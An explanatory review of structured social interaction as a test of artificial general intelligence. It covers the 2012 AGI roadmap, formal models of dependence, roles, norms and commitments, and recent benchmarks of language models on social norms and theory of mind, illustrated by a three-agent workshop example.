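# Structured social interaction as a test of artificial general intelligence: goal adoption, negotiation, leadership and group organisation

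## The social scenarios missing from the 2012 AGI roadmap

Structured social interaction is interaction between agents that have their own goals and some standing relation to one another, such as partners in a firm or rivals for the same contract. It includes helping another agent reach a goal, bargaining, making decisions together, and organising and leading a group. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about a state of affairs, such as a person, a program or a robot. That state of affairs is the agent's goal, for example a finished order or a cup of coffee on the table.

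*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) laid out a roadmap for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Its twelve authors came from IBM Research, several universities and a few small companies and institutes, and much of its material came from a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. Near the end, the paper listed areas that its proposed tests covered badly or not at all, including structured social interaction, which it discussed in two sentences.

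The omission matters because of the roadmap's goal, which came from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research. He held that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted systems that could learn those jobs as people do, rather than a special program for each. Most paid work involves colleagues, customers or a boss, so a test without such dealings misses a good part of what the roadmap was meant to measure.

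### Competencies, scenarios and tasks

The roadmap combines a list of competencies, which are testable abilities that a general intelligence ought to have, with a list of settings. It names 14 broad areas of competency: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (moving about and using tools), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling self and other, building and creation, and quantitative skill. Each area has a handful of sub-areas. The authors describe the list as intuitive and doubt that cognitive science could yet supply a rigorous one. They argue that without such a list, a tester too easily picks an environment first and then only the tasks that suit it.

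A scenario is a set of tasks in a specified environment, together with assumptions about how the agent meets the things and the other agents there. The authors count seven scenarios but give only six a heading of their own. In these six, an agent

- learns to play video games that its developers have never seen;
- attends a preschool, as a robot or as a character in a virtual world;
- works through the grade-school reading curriculum;
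- retells stories and scenes in another medium;
- joins a high-school class as a virtual student;
- walks into a strange house, as a robot, and makes coffee (the "Wozniak test", after a remark by Steve Wozniak of Apple).

The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment criterion, which sits at the far corner of the authors' chart.

Tasks link the list of scenarios to the list of 14 areas. In the robot preschool, for example, a teacher moves the robot's body into a posture, and the robot must stand up normally and then return to that posture, which tests its sense of its own body. In the strange house, the robot may have to manage with a drip pot that is missing its top, which tests physical reasoning. For a full test suite, the tasks within a scenario would together have to cover all 14 areas, and each task would need a performance measure, numerical wherever possible. The authors foresaw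 that a bundle of narrow programs, one per task, might pass such a suite.

### How much social structure the scenarios held

The list of competencies has plenty of social content. The area "social interaction" has six sub-areas: communication, appropriateness, social inference, cooperation, competition and relationships. Elsewhere, planning includes social planning, motivation includes altruism, and modelling self and other includes theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want, intend and feel. Social organisation is listed, a little oddly, under building and creation, alongside physical construction with objects.

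Little of this appears in the article's example tasks. Only one of the ten belongs to social interaction. In it, the robot has knocked on the wrong door, or the householder is out or does not want it in the house, and the robot must recognise this and respond suitably. Among the other nine, one is a false-belief question about a ball and two boxes, and another has the robot follow a host's gestures to the kitchen. In the navigation example, people appear only as obstacles to avoid, along with walls, furniture and pets.

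The scenarios differ in how much social interaction they involve. A video-game player scores against a preprogrammed opponent or a story line, and the set-up gives it no way to make a deal with either. The preschool is more social, with a circle of chairs for conversation, a corner for ball play "alone or with others" and another for acting out roles. In the reading and story comprehension scenarios, other agents affect the result only if the tester adds group exercises.

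Making coffee in an unfamiliar house involves another person throughout. The robot has to knock, explain itself and wait to be invited in. It may ask questions of the householder, who has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of robots, and it must make the coffee to that person's taste. It therefore has to find out what someone else wants and act on it. But the householder has no goal that conflicts with the robot's, and the robot has nothing to offer or withhold. Once the robot is inside, a notice on the kitchen wall giving the location of the beans and the preferred strength would replace most of the householder's part in the test.

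The physical half of that scenario is much closer to being achieved than it was in 2012, when the roadmap described robotics as falling short in several ways. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes a wheeled robot, Memo, that fills, tamps and locks the filter of an espresso machine, brews the coffee and serves it. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that in 2026 the company Figure sent a humanoid robot into 30 homes that had not been used in its training, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. In a controlled comparison, Figure's model completed 56% of whole tasks after pretraining on data of human behaviour, compared with 9% for a comparable model without that pretraining. These results demonstrate progress in perception and movement, but they don't show how a robot would behave if it found that it was not welcome.

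The virtual high school comes closest to a structured social setting. The agent attends a real class through a large screen, on which the teacher, the students and the agent appear as simple avatars. The test does not score speech recognition and similar low-level skills, which hidden staff may supply. Adams and colleagues consider it critical that the agent understand human minds and make use of "classroom-related social relations". They suggest assessing its social performance with student surveys and standard psychological measures, and add that testers could also measure how its presence affects the other students' learning. That last idea is a good one because it scores an agent partly by its effect on the people around it. But Adams and colleagues do not say which social relations they mean, and their one example task for this scenario is to make progress through the problems in a textbook.

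Some of this thinness comes from the earlier work on which the roadmap builds. *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) outlined eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence, and derived from them twelve requirements for the design of an agent. The roadmap adopts both lists with small changes, and its scenarios are meant to include all eight characteristics. The fourth characteristic is "Other agents impact performance."

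This condition is weak as a requirement for tests, because a stranger who blocks a corridor satisfies it. The other agents need not have goals that the tested agent could help or hinder, or stand in any particular relation to it. None of the twelve requirements mentions other agents either; they cover matters such as knowledge, deliberation and learning. A scenario could therefore meet every condition and contain almost no social structure. This does not contradict Laird and Wray, who presented their requirements as necessary and assumed that the list was not yet sufficient.

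The roadmap's chart of scenarios also has a social axis, drawn from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed that parents, teachers and skilled peers help a child do things just beyond what the child could do alone. Other people are mostly helpers in this account, and they have roughly the same role in the scenarios.

### The remaining whitespace

Under the heading "Remaining Whitespace", Adams and colleagues name three areas that might need more attention: aesthetic appreciation and performance, structured social interaction, and a mixed group of skills that demand a lot of integration, such as complex rescues or shopping in a physical shop. They explain structured social interaction with an open list of examples and no definitions. The list divides into seven competencies if the items they pair are kept together. The table explains each competency in plain language and gives the nearest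 sub-area in the roadmap's own list of competencies. Adams and colleagues do not make this comparison, and some of the matches are loose.

| Competency | What it involves | Nearest sub-area in the 2012 list |
|---|---|---|
| Goal adoption | Coming to have a goal because one believes that another agent has it | Altruism, under motivation |
| Collaboration | Working with others towards a shared result | Cooperation |
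| Competition and exploitation | Pursuing a goal against a rival, or turning another's weak position to one's own gain | Competition; nothing for exploitation |
| Negotiation | Settling terms when interests partly conflict | None |
| Discourse and joint decision making | Talking a question through and deciding it as a group | Communication, for the talking only |
| Group organisation | Dividing up work and responsibility | Social organisation, under building and creation |
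| Leadership | Getting others to follow a common course | None |

The paper then says that scenarios of this kind would have to represent and assess social setups, the mental states of individuals, and the possible consequences for the agent's own goals. A social setup consists of who is present, who depends on whom, and which roles, norms and commitments hold. Saying that the scenarios need these representations could mean that either the agent or the tester needs them, and both seem to. An agent will bargain badly if it has no idea what the other side wants, and a tester who has not written down who depends on whom will struggle to score what the agent did.

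If the agent does need them, that affects how to build it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes deliberative agents, which hold internal representations of their surroundings and reason about them, from reactive agents, which follow rules linking a condition directly to an action. Hybrid agents combine the two. A purely reactive agent might get through the wrong-door task with a rule such as "if refused, apologise and leave", but it would have no internal model of a social setup to consult in situations its rules did not cover.

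Adams and colleagues supplied no task or metric for any of the seven competencies under this heading, although their method requires both. Instead, they invited other researchers to suggest scenarios.

The list of competency areas stayed in use longer than the scenarios, at least in research on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind in software. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) used the list to sort more than 900 projects across 84 architectures, and *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (2025) still cites it as a basis for evaluation. The 2016 review counts social interaction among the areas the roadmap added to earlier lists of abilities. It also reports that very few architectures supported theory of mind, so a demanding social scenario would have been premature for most of them.

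Many of the systems one would now test in such a scenario are language-model agents. These use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, to work over many steps with tools or other agents. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of these systems, treats social environments as a distinct setting because they add norms, negotiation and strategic responses. It recommends giving agents in these environments richer observations and having them escalate decisions more readily.

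Tests have moved in the same direction. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the simulated environments in which programs learn by trial and reward, text-based games such as the TextArena collection now require negotiation and deception. This goes well beyond the preprogrammed opponents in the 2012 video-game scenario. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for everyday interactions between people and robots, covers 15 social skills, including reading social signals, giving emotional support and following norms.

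Research systems still analyse social interaction more often than they take part in it. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review of systems that interpret human behaviour from several kinds of input, found social perception in every system and social reasoning in about 95% of them. Only about 42% implemented social interaction, which the review defines as real-time exchange in which each side adapts to the other. The review covers work on understanding behaviour, so its sample probably leans towards analysis, and the 42% figure does not measure how well those systems performed. But a system that only interprets other people's exchanges never has to bargain or keep a promise, and most of the competencies in the table require the agent to take part in the exchange.

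### Three agents in a workshop

In a simple example of the missing kind of scenario, three agents, A, B and C, share a workshop with one machine and one van. A is the agent under test. A and B each have an order due on Friday. The machine needs a repair that only C can do, and C needs parts that A holds to do it. All three also need the workshop's licence renewed.

Suppose A hands over the parts on Tuesday and C has the machine running by Wednesday. B has been waiting for the machine too, and if B gets to it first and keeps it until Friday, A's apparently sensible decision will have helped make its own order late. To foresee this, A has to represent the social setup, in which it holds the parts, only C can do the repair, and both A and B want the machine afterwards. It also needs some view of B's mental state, in particular whether B knows about the repair and means to start at once. And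 it has to work out how losing a day or two would affect its own order.

A could instead withhold the parts until B agrees to take turns. This would start a negotiation, and C's repair would have to wait for the outcome. If A also demanded the van for the whole week, B might have to accept, and A would have moved from bargaining towards exploitation. B and C might then be less forthcoming when the three of them turned to the licence. A notice on the wall could not replace B or C, because their actions depend on what A does and what they expect from A.

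It is also unclear what would count as a good performance by A. Anyone can check whether A's order went out on Friday, but A could also achieve that by keeping B away from the machine all week.

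## Representing the social setup: dependence, roles, norms and commitments

Whether A wrongs B by keeping it away from the machine all week depends on what they have agreed and what the workshop's rules allow. Since the 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs or robots) have developed ways to write down each layer of a social setup, mostly for systems whose designers supplied the structure by hand. Newer work tests whether language models can infer this structure from text or from watching others.

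### Dependence

*Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) defines dependence in terms of goals and powers. One agent depends on another for an action and a goal if the first has the goal but lacks the skill, resources or right conditions to achieve it, and the second can bring it about by that action. This holds whether or not either agent knows it. The goals and powers of all the agents together determine the whole network of dependence.

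In the workshop, A and B both need C's repair to finish their orders, so both depend on C. Suppose C earns a fee for the repair but cannot do it without A's parts. C then depends on A for the fee. B also depends on A, even though they have no dealings over the parts, because the repair B needs requires them. Castelfranchi calls this indirect dependence and warns that two dependence links in a row do not always produce it. If C needed A only for a lift home, B's order would not depend on A. An agent has power over those who depend on it, so A has some power over B here, even if neither has noticed.

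A and C need each other for different goals, A for its order and C for its fee. Castelfranchi calls this reciprocal dependence and treats it as the basis of exchange. This dependence encourages cheating, because one side can get what it wants and then stop cooperating. Once C has the parts, it could fit them to another customer's machine for a higher fee, leaving A with neither the parts nor a working machine.

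Suppose, by contrast, that renewing the licence takes all three signatures. Each agent then needs the others to achieve the same goal. This is mutual dependence, the basis of cooperation in the strict sense. An agent that refuses to sign loses the licence too, so cheating is self-defeating as long as every contribution is necessary. If two signatures were enough, C could leave the work to the others and still benefit from the renewal.

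An agent acts on its own picture of the network, and Castelfranchi describes several ways that picture can be wrong. The agent may think it depends on someone when it doesn't, may not know of someone who could help, or may know that person without realising that it needs them. If B doesn't know that A has the parts, it will press C to hurry, which won't help. If A doesn't know about a second mechanic, it may accept worse terms from C than it has to. Correcting the picture can also give an agent new goals. Once B learns that A has the parts, it has a reason to stay on good terms with A.

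### Roles and norms in MOISE+

Dependence covers what agents need from one another, but not what they may or must do. To cover this, a description of the workshop needs roles (positions such as mechanic or tenant) and norms (rules that members of a group expect one another to follow). *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) introduced MOISE+, a three-part formal model that combines roles and norms with the group's goals.

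The structural part lists the groups, their roles and the links between roles, such as who can communicate with whom. The workshop could be one group with the roles of parts holder, mechanic, machine user and tenant. The functional part breaks a shared goal into a tree of subgoals and groups these into missions that an agent can commit to. For the machine, the subgoals would be to deliver the parts, do the repair and agree on a timetable. The third part, called "deontic" in the 2002 title and normative in later documents, connects the roles to the missions. *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (2010) gives the notation obl(ρ, m, tc), meaning that an agent in role ρ ought to follow mission m under the time constraint tc. Permissions have the same form, with "per" in place of "obl".

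For the workshop, the normative part might look like this:

| Role | Agents now in the role | Obligation or permission | Mission | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts holder | A | Obligation | Deliver the parts | Tuesday |
| Mechanic | C | Obligation | Repair the machine | Wednesday |
| Machine user | A, B | Permission | Draw up the timetable | Wednesday |
| Tenant | A, B, C | Obligation | Sign the licence form | Friday |

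A small change in such a table alters how to judge an action. If the first row is an obligation, A breaks a rule by withholding the parts until B agrees to take turns, but if it is a permission, the same move is ordinary bargaining. The norms attach to roles, so a mechanic who replaces C takes over the obligation to do the repair without any change to the rules. An example in *J-Moise+* (2007) has the same pattern. In a group writing a paper, the editor is permitted to take on one mission, and the writers are obliged to take on two others.

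The model also shows what an agent might store. In the Moise software, an agent's beliefs include who plays which role in which group, who has committed to which mission, and which obligations are in force, with their goals and deadlines. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the model's roles and missions to agents that learn by trial and reward.

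### Commitments

An obligation in the Moise software names an agent, a norm, a goal and a deadline, but not the party to whom the agent owes the result. A commitment does name that party. *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations* (Torroni, Chesani and colleagues, 2009) describes a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor some result. In its notation, C(x, y, p) means that debtor x owes creditor y the result p outright, and CC(x, y, p, q) means that x will owe y the result q if the condition p comes true.

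Suppose C tells A that it will repair the machine by Wednesday if A delivers the parts. This creates the conditional commitment

CC(C, A, parts delivered, machine repaired by Wednesday).

C is the debtor, and only the debtor can create a commitment. When A delivers the parts, the condition is met and C owes the repair unconditionally. C discharges the commitment by getting the machine to run. C can also cancel the commitment, though a debtor who cancels usually takes on a new one as compensation, such as paying for a hired machine. A, as the creditor, can release C from the commitment, perhaps because A's customer has withdrawn the order.

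Two further operations change the parties. C can delegate the repair to another mechanic, who becomes the new debtor, and A can assign the benefit to B, who becomes the new creditor. If the parts have been delivered but the machine is still broken when Wednesday ends, and C has not been released, C has violated the commitment.

Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* adds an organisational context, the body within which a commitment arises and which may enforce it. In an eBay sale, the context is eBay, which might penalise a seller who does not ship the goods.

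Commitments are practical for testing agents because an outside observer can check them from a record of messages and deliveries. Earlier approaches defined the meaning of a message by the beliefs and intentions behind it, which an observer can hardly check. Under Singh's criterion, an agent complies if it never ends up as the debtor of a commitment whose condition has come true but whose result has not. The record would show whether A kept its promises, but not whether A was wise to make two that conflict.

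### Shared minds and individual minds

These layers describe a group from the outside, and researchers have disagreed about whether that is enough. According to Singh, the first researchers on multi-agent systems tried to reduce commitments to mutual beliefs and joint intentions. On this view, something like a shared mind holds a team together. A mutual belief is one that every member holds, that every member believes every other member holds, and so on without end.

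Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997) criticises that view. It argues that the "real glue" of joint activity is the social goals of individual members, including goals about what the others think and do. Castelfranchi adds that minds and agreements alone do not explain cooperation, because agents also live within objective structures, such as a network of dependence, that can arise without anyone's awareness and then affect what everyone wants.

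Singh agrees that social relations do not reduce to mental states, but his account relies on psychology even less. He holds that a commitment can exist whatever the parties believe or intend. Each member of a team can have commitments to the team as a whole without mutual belief, and even without knowing who the other members are.

The workshop example partly supports each side. A, B and C could sign the licence form on different days without ever discussing it, and the renewal would still go through. Taking turns at the machine requires more common ground. If A thinks the turn changes at noon and B thinks it changes in the evening, their commitment to take turns will not prevent a quarrel. But they need to share only that one detail, and requiring an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs seems excessive. A tester could never verify such a series, but can build dependence and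 commitments into the scenario.

### Recovering the structure from text

A designer can write down the social setup of a workshop, but an agent in an unfamiliar place has to work out the setup itself. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether writing down the social situation first helps a language model. In the paper, a social world model keeps a structured record of a social situation and predicts how it will change. For each step of a story, the record includes the state of the surroundings, what each agent observes and does, and mental states such as beliefs and goals.

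In the main experiment, one model turned a story or conversation into a record in this format without seeing the question. A second model then received both the original text and the record, and answered questions about what the characters believed. Adding the record improved the score in 30 of 35 combinations of model and task. The largest average gain, 11 percentage points, came on FANToM, a set of conversations in which speakers leave and return and so miss part of what the others say. OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly for 41.5% of these conversations without the record and 62.3% with it.

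Writing the record and reasoning from it were partly separate skills. On another task, the smaller o3-mini was worse than o1 at answering questions, yet its records raised o1's accuracy from 83.5% to 94.3%, more than o1's own records did. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 of o1's errors and traced 79.7% to a misreading of the social context and only 7.8% to faulty reasoning afterwards. The models in the main experiment are now old, and stronger ones may gain less from the extra step.

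The format has no separate entry for dependence, roles or commitments. A model could mention them under the state of the surroundings, but the five question sets mostly cover who believes what, often about where an object is. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar list and adds constraints such as budget, time and social pressure. Neither format alone would prompt a model to record that B needs A's parts. The gains that Zhou and colleagues found are good evidence that explicit records help in general, but only indirect evidence that recording the social setup helps.

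*The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) examines the social setup more directly, using film dialogue. Two native speakers labelled the characters' relationships and power in each of 100 scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films. The researchers then measured how well six models agreed with these labels, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | Two people |
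|---|---|---|
| Type of relationship, French | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Difference in power, French | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Type of relationship, Egyptian Arabic | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Difference in power, Egyptian Arabic | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as good as a second person at recognising the type of relationship but much worse at judging who had more power. The models also tended to label coercion and control through rewards as legitimate authority. People disagreed about power too. One annotator saw an abusive father in one film as exercising parental authority, while the other saw domination. A scenario like the workshop avoids part of this problem because its designer fixes the goals and powers, so the correct answer about dependence follows from the definition.

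Roles are harder to recognise when one agent has several, as when A is both B's rival for the machine and B's partner over the licence. *ZenGen* (2026) includes this case in its definition of a test of role expectations.

An agent also needs to predict how others will respond to its actions. Zhou and colleagues had an agent predict the next social state before choosing an action, which improved scores in most of the pairings they tried, by up to 18%. However, its partner was always the language model GPT-4o. The score also measured whether the agent reached its goals, so an agent might score well without predicting its partner's reaction correctly.

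In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) audited 113 works and found only two whose main evaluation compared a forecast with a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter. Neither used a language model. Both turned up only in a late, targeted search, so the audit may have missed others. Even so, it found little direct evidence that language models can forecast how people will respond to the models' actions.

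### Learning unwritten norms

Language models predict familiar norms well, as *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports. But a newcomer to a workshop or an office also encounters local rules that appear in no training text, and three benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can learn them.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models in simulated group chats, 1,000 for each model. A language model played the other members, who followed a hidden norm and reacted when the tested model broke it. In one type of chat, students answered bad exam results with dark jokes and disapproved of sympathy. After a reprimand, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down 84.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the weakest model, Mistral Medium 3.1. Models backed down more often after direct rebukes than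 after mockery.

A model that apologises whenever anyone objects would do well on this measure without having understood the norm. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also checked whether seeing more examples before its first mistake made a model less likely to break the norm again. The correlations were modest for Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), and indistinguishable from zero for the other four models. Habit also interfered, as the models followed norms of informal address 99% of the time but norms of formal address only 64%.

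*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 arbitrary norms that they could not know in advance, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. The model is a newcomer on a simple grid representing a place such as a café or shop, where a red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps of watching and acting, it has to complete tasks in new situations without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals but completed only 55.3% of tasks without a violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44.0% without a violation, and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. The best human result for each norm averaged 88.0%, which shows that the tasks are solvable but not how well a typical person would do.

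The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then watched 173 moves break this rule without penalty, but revised its view only after it was penalised itself. In the workshop, an agent like this would have to annoy B before it learned that nobody runs the machine after six, even if it had watched B switch off on time all week. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms, which raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

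In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave a small model questions that it could answer better with help from two others, which helped only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". The model did not learn the rule when given a memory of past exchanges. Adding a component that edited its messages to fit the group helped, though the results varied with the rule and with the model that ran the component.

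Wynn and colleagues then gave the other members personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the rule, and the versions that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. It remained unselective even when answers were limited to 200 words and the habits took up as much space as an opening sonnet. With the strongest model running the component, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Some of that fall may reflect a lack of space, but an agent that had identified the rule could have dropped the sonnet. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. If C always wears a red cap and always fills in the machine's logbook, A has to find out which of the two the others would mind C stopping.

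## Representing what other agents believe, want and intend

A can infer what B ought to do from roles, norms and commitments. To predict what B will do, A also needs some idea of what B believes and wants, and B's beliefs may differ from A's and from the facts.

### Keeping beliefs apart

The 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues has one task that tests whether an agent can represent what someone else believes. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, Ben asks him where the ball is, and the tested agent has to say where Sam thinks it is. Psychologists call this a false-belief task and have used such tasks with young children since the 1980s.

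An agent with a single record of where things are would answer "the blue box". To answer correctly, it has to store Sam's belief separately from the ball's position. The full story involves at least five entries:

| | Before Sam leaves | After Ben moves the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Actual position | Red box | Blue box |
| Ben's belief | Red box | Blue box |
| Sam's belief | Red box | Red box |
| What Ben thinks Sam believes | Red box | Red box |
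| What Sam thinks Ben believes | Red box | Red box |

An event changes the beliefs of only those who see it or hear about it. The last two rows are beliefs about beliefs, and they can be wrong even when the person's belief about the ball is right. If Sam had secretly watched through a window, he would know that the ball was in the blue box, but Ben would still expect him to say red. The fourth row also explains Ben's question. Ben knows where the ball is and expects Sam to get it wrong, so he is probably teasing or testing him.

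### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The agent learns from the story who saw what. Goals are often harder to establish, because people don't always announce them and an observer has to infer them from what they do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Bayesian models among the earlier ways of giving programs a theory of mind. In these models, the observer starts with a probability for each possible goal. It multiplies each one by the probability that an agent with that goal would make the observed move, then rescales the results so they add to 1.

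Suppose B comes into the workshop one evening, either to use the machine or to load the van, and A considers the two equally likely. B walks to the back of the room. A thinks B would do this with probability 0.8 if B wanted the machine and 0.2 if B wanted the van. The probability that B wants the machine becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

If B then makes a second move with the same two probabilities, the new starting point is 0.80, and the result is

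(0.8 × 0.80) / (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.94.

Each such move multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1. The result also depends on A's initial estimate. If A had first given the machine only a 10% chance, the same two moves would have raised this to 31% and then 64%.

The calculation assumes that the second move adds evidence beyond the first. If everyone who walks to the back also makes the second move, seeing it should not change A's mind. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 usually come from a model of how B would pursue each goal given what B believes. If B thinks the machine is still broken, walking to the back of the room is weak evidence that B wants to use it. B may also know that A is watching and try to mislead A. If B is equally likely to make the move under either goal, A learns nothing from it. To allow for deception, A needs to consider what B expects A to conclude.

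### Beliefs about beliefs

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model for an agent that cannot see everything. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result over time. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to the interactive POMDP, in which each possible state also includes a model of the other agent's beliefs, goals and way of choosing actions.

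These models come in levels. A level-0 agent treats others as part of its surroundings. A level-1 agent treats others as level-0 agents, a level-2 agent treats them as level-1 agents, and so on. Suppose A usually starts work at eight and B at nine. If B reasons at level 1, it expects A at eight out of habit and arrives at half past seven to get the machine first. If A reasons at level 2, it foresees this and arrives at seven. The designer has to stop at some level, or the agent would face the same endless series of beliefs that made mutual belief impossible to verify.

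After each move by B, A compares what B did with what each candidate model of B would have done, and adjusts the models' weights by Bayes' rule. A also has to update the beliefs inside each candidate, since B may have seen something new. The amount of computation grows quickly. To predict what one candidate will do, A has to solve that candidate's planning problem, which at higher levels contains candidate models of A, each with its own planning problem. With ten candidates at every level, A has roughly 10 problems to solve at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. If every agent models two others in this way, the figures become 20, 400 and 8,000. Each problem also becomes harder the further ahead the agent plans.

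### Mental-state reasoning or surface cues

Language models do not have to solve these equations and are not designed to keep a table of beliefs. According to *ToMBench* (2024), Kosinski and, separately, Bubeck's group found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief tasks, which suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously. Other assessments contradicted this, and sceptics suspected a "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

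Tomer Ullman tested this suspicion in 2023 by making small changes to standard stories. In one, a person looks at a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she expected chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reply that many errors on such tests come from poor knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a model that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag.

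The reply has some merit, because an agent could store everyone's beliefs separately and still be wrong about who can see what. But models that process images make similar mistakes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine of them the Director Task, in which someone gives instructions about a set of objects but cannot see all of them. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made the egocentric error of ignoring that person's limited view on 78% of trials. This was closer to children's performance than to adults', though reasoning helped several models considerably. The same models attributed too little intention to animated triangles that moved as if they had minds, and no single model came closest to typical adults on both tests. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports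 similar unevenness among 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on CogToM, a benchmark with 46 types of task.

Questions about nested beliefs can sometimes be answered by another kind of shortcut. Suppose A and B both see C put a spare key in a drawer, and later A alone sees C move it to a shelf. Working out where A thinks B thinks the key is requires going back to the first event. If B had also seen the second move, the key's actual position would be the right answer, and there would be no need to consider B. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, counted how many different events determine the beliefs at each level of a question. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only three of the 120 questions with four nested beliefs depended on four different events. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the object's final position or the answer to a shallower question.

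You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event. The table gives the percentage that Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol each answered correctly without extended reasoning.

| Nested beliefs in the question | GPT-6 Sol | Mean of four models |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92.0 | 73.5 |
| Two | 62.0 | 44.6 |
| Three | 58.5 | 43.6 |
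| Four | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Five | 36.0 | 21.9 |

With extended reasoning switched on, the mean for four nested beliefs was 60.5%, so the low scores in the table partly reflect running the models without it. In a small pilot, people answered 33.3% of the questions correctly overall and only 6.7% of those with four nested beliefs, compared with 41.7% of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. However, they could not reread the stories, while the models had access to the text throughout. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), recommends testing people under the same conditions as AI systems. The pilot did not do this, so although it shows that shortcuts help people too, its results cannot be used to rank people against the models.

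You et al. also examined the internal workings of two smaller open models. When a model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event cut the probability of its answer by a factor of more than 100,000. Hiding the paragraphs that settled the intermediate layers of belief had much less effect. This is evidence that correct answers don't come only from surface cues, at least for these models and questions. Many wrong answers would have been right for a question with fewer nested beliefs, as if the model had reported what B believes when asked what A thinks B believes. With four nested beliefs, this was true of 75% of one model's errors and 50% of the other's.

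Keeping explicit records reduced the problem. In one set-up, a model recorded each event once, with who saw it and who knew that they had seen it, and a short program then looked up the answers. With extended reasoning on, this raised the mean score for four nested beliefs from 60.5% to 83.2%. In a smaller check, the program answered every question correctly when given perfect records, so the remaining errors there came from the models' records. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with written records of social situations also suggest that explicit records help.

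### Answering a question and acting on the answer

In all of these tests, the agent answers questions about other minds. In a workshop, an agent has to use what it knows about B when deciding what to do, without being asked about B first. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they leave this out. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward the best possible response would have earned minus what the agent earned, added up over all rounds.

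Language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, yet its regret was 0.97 points per round, close to the average of 1.00 for random play. If it had played the move that beats its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.05. The models tended to play all three moves about equally often, which protects a player against any opponent but misses the chance to beat one that never varies.

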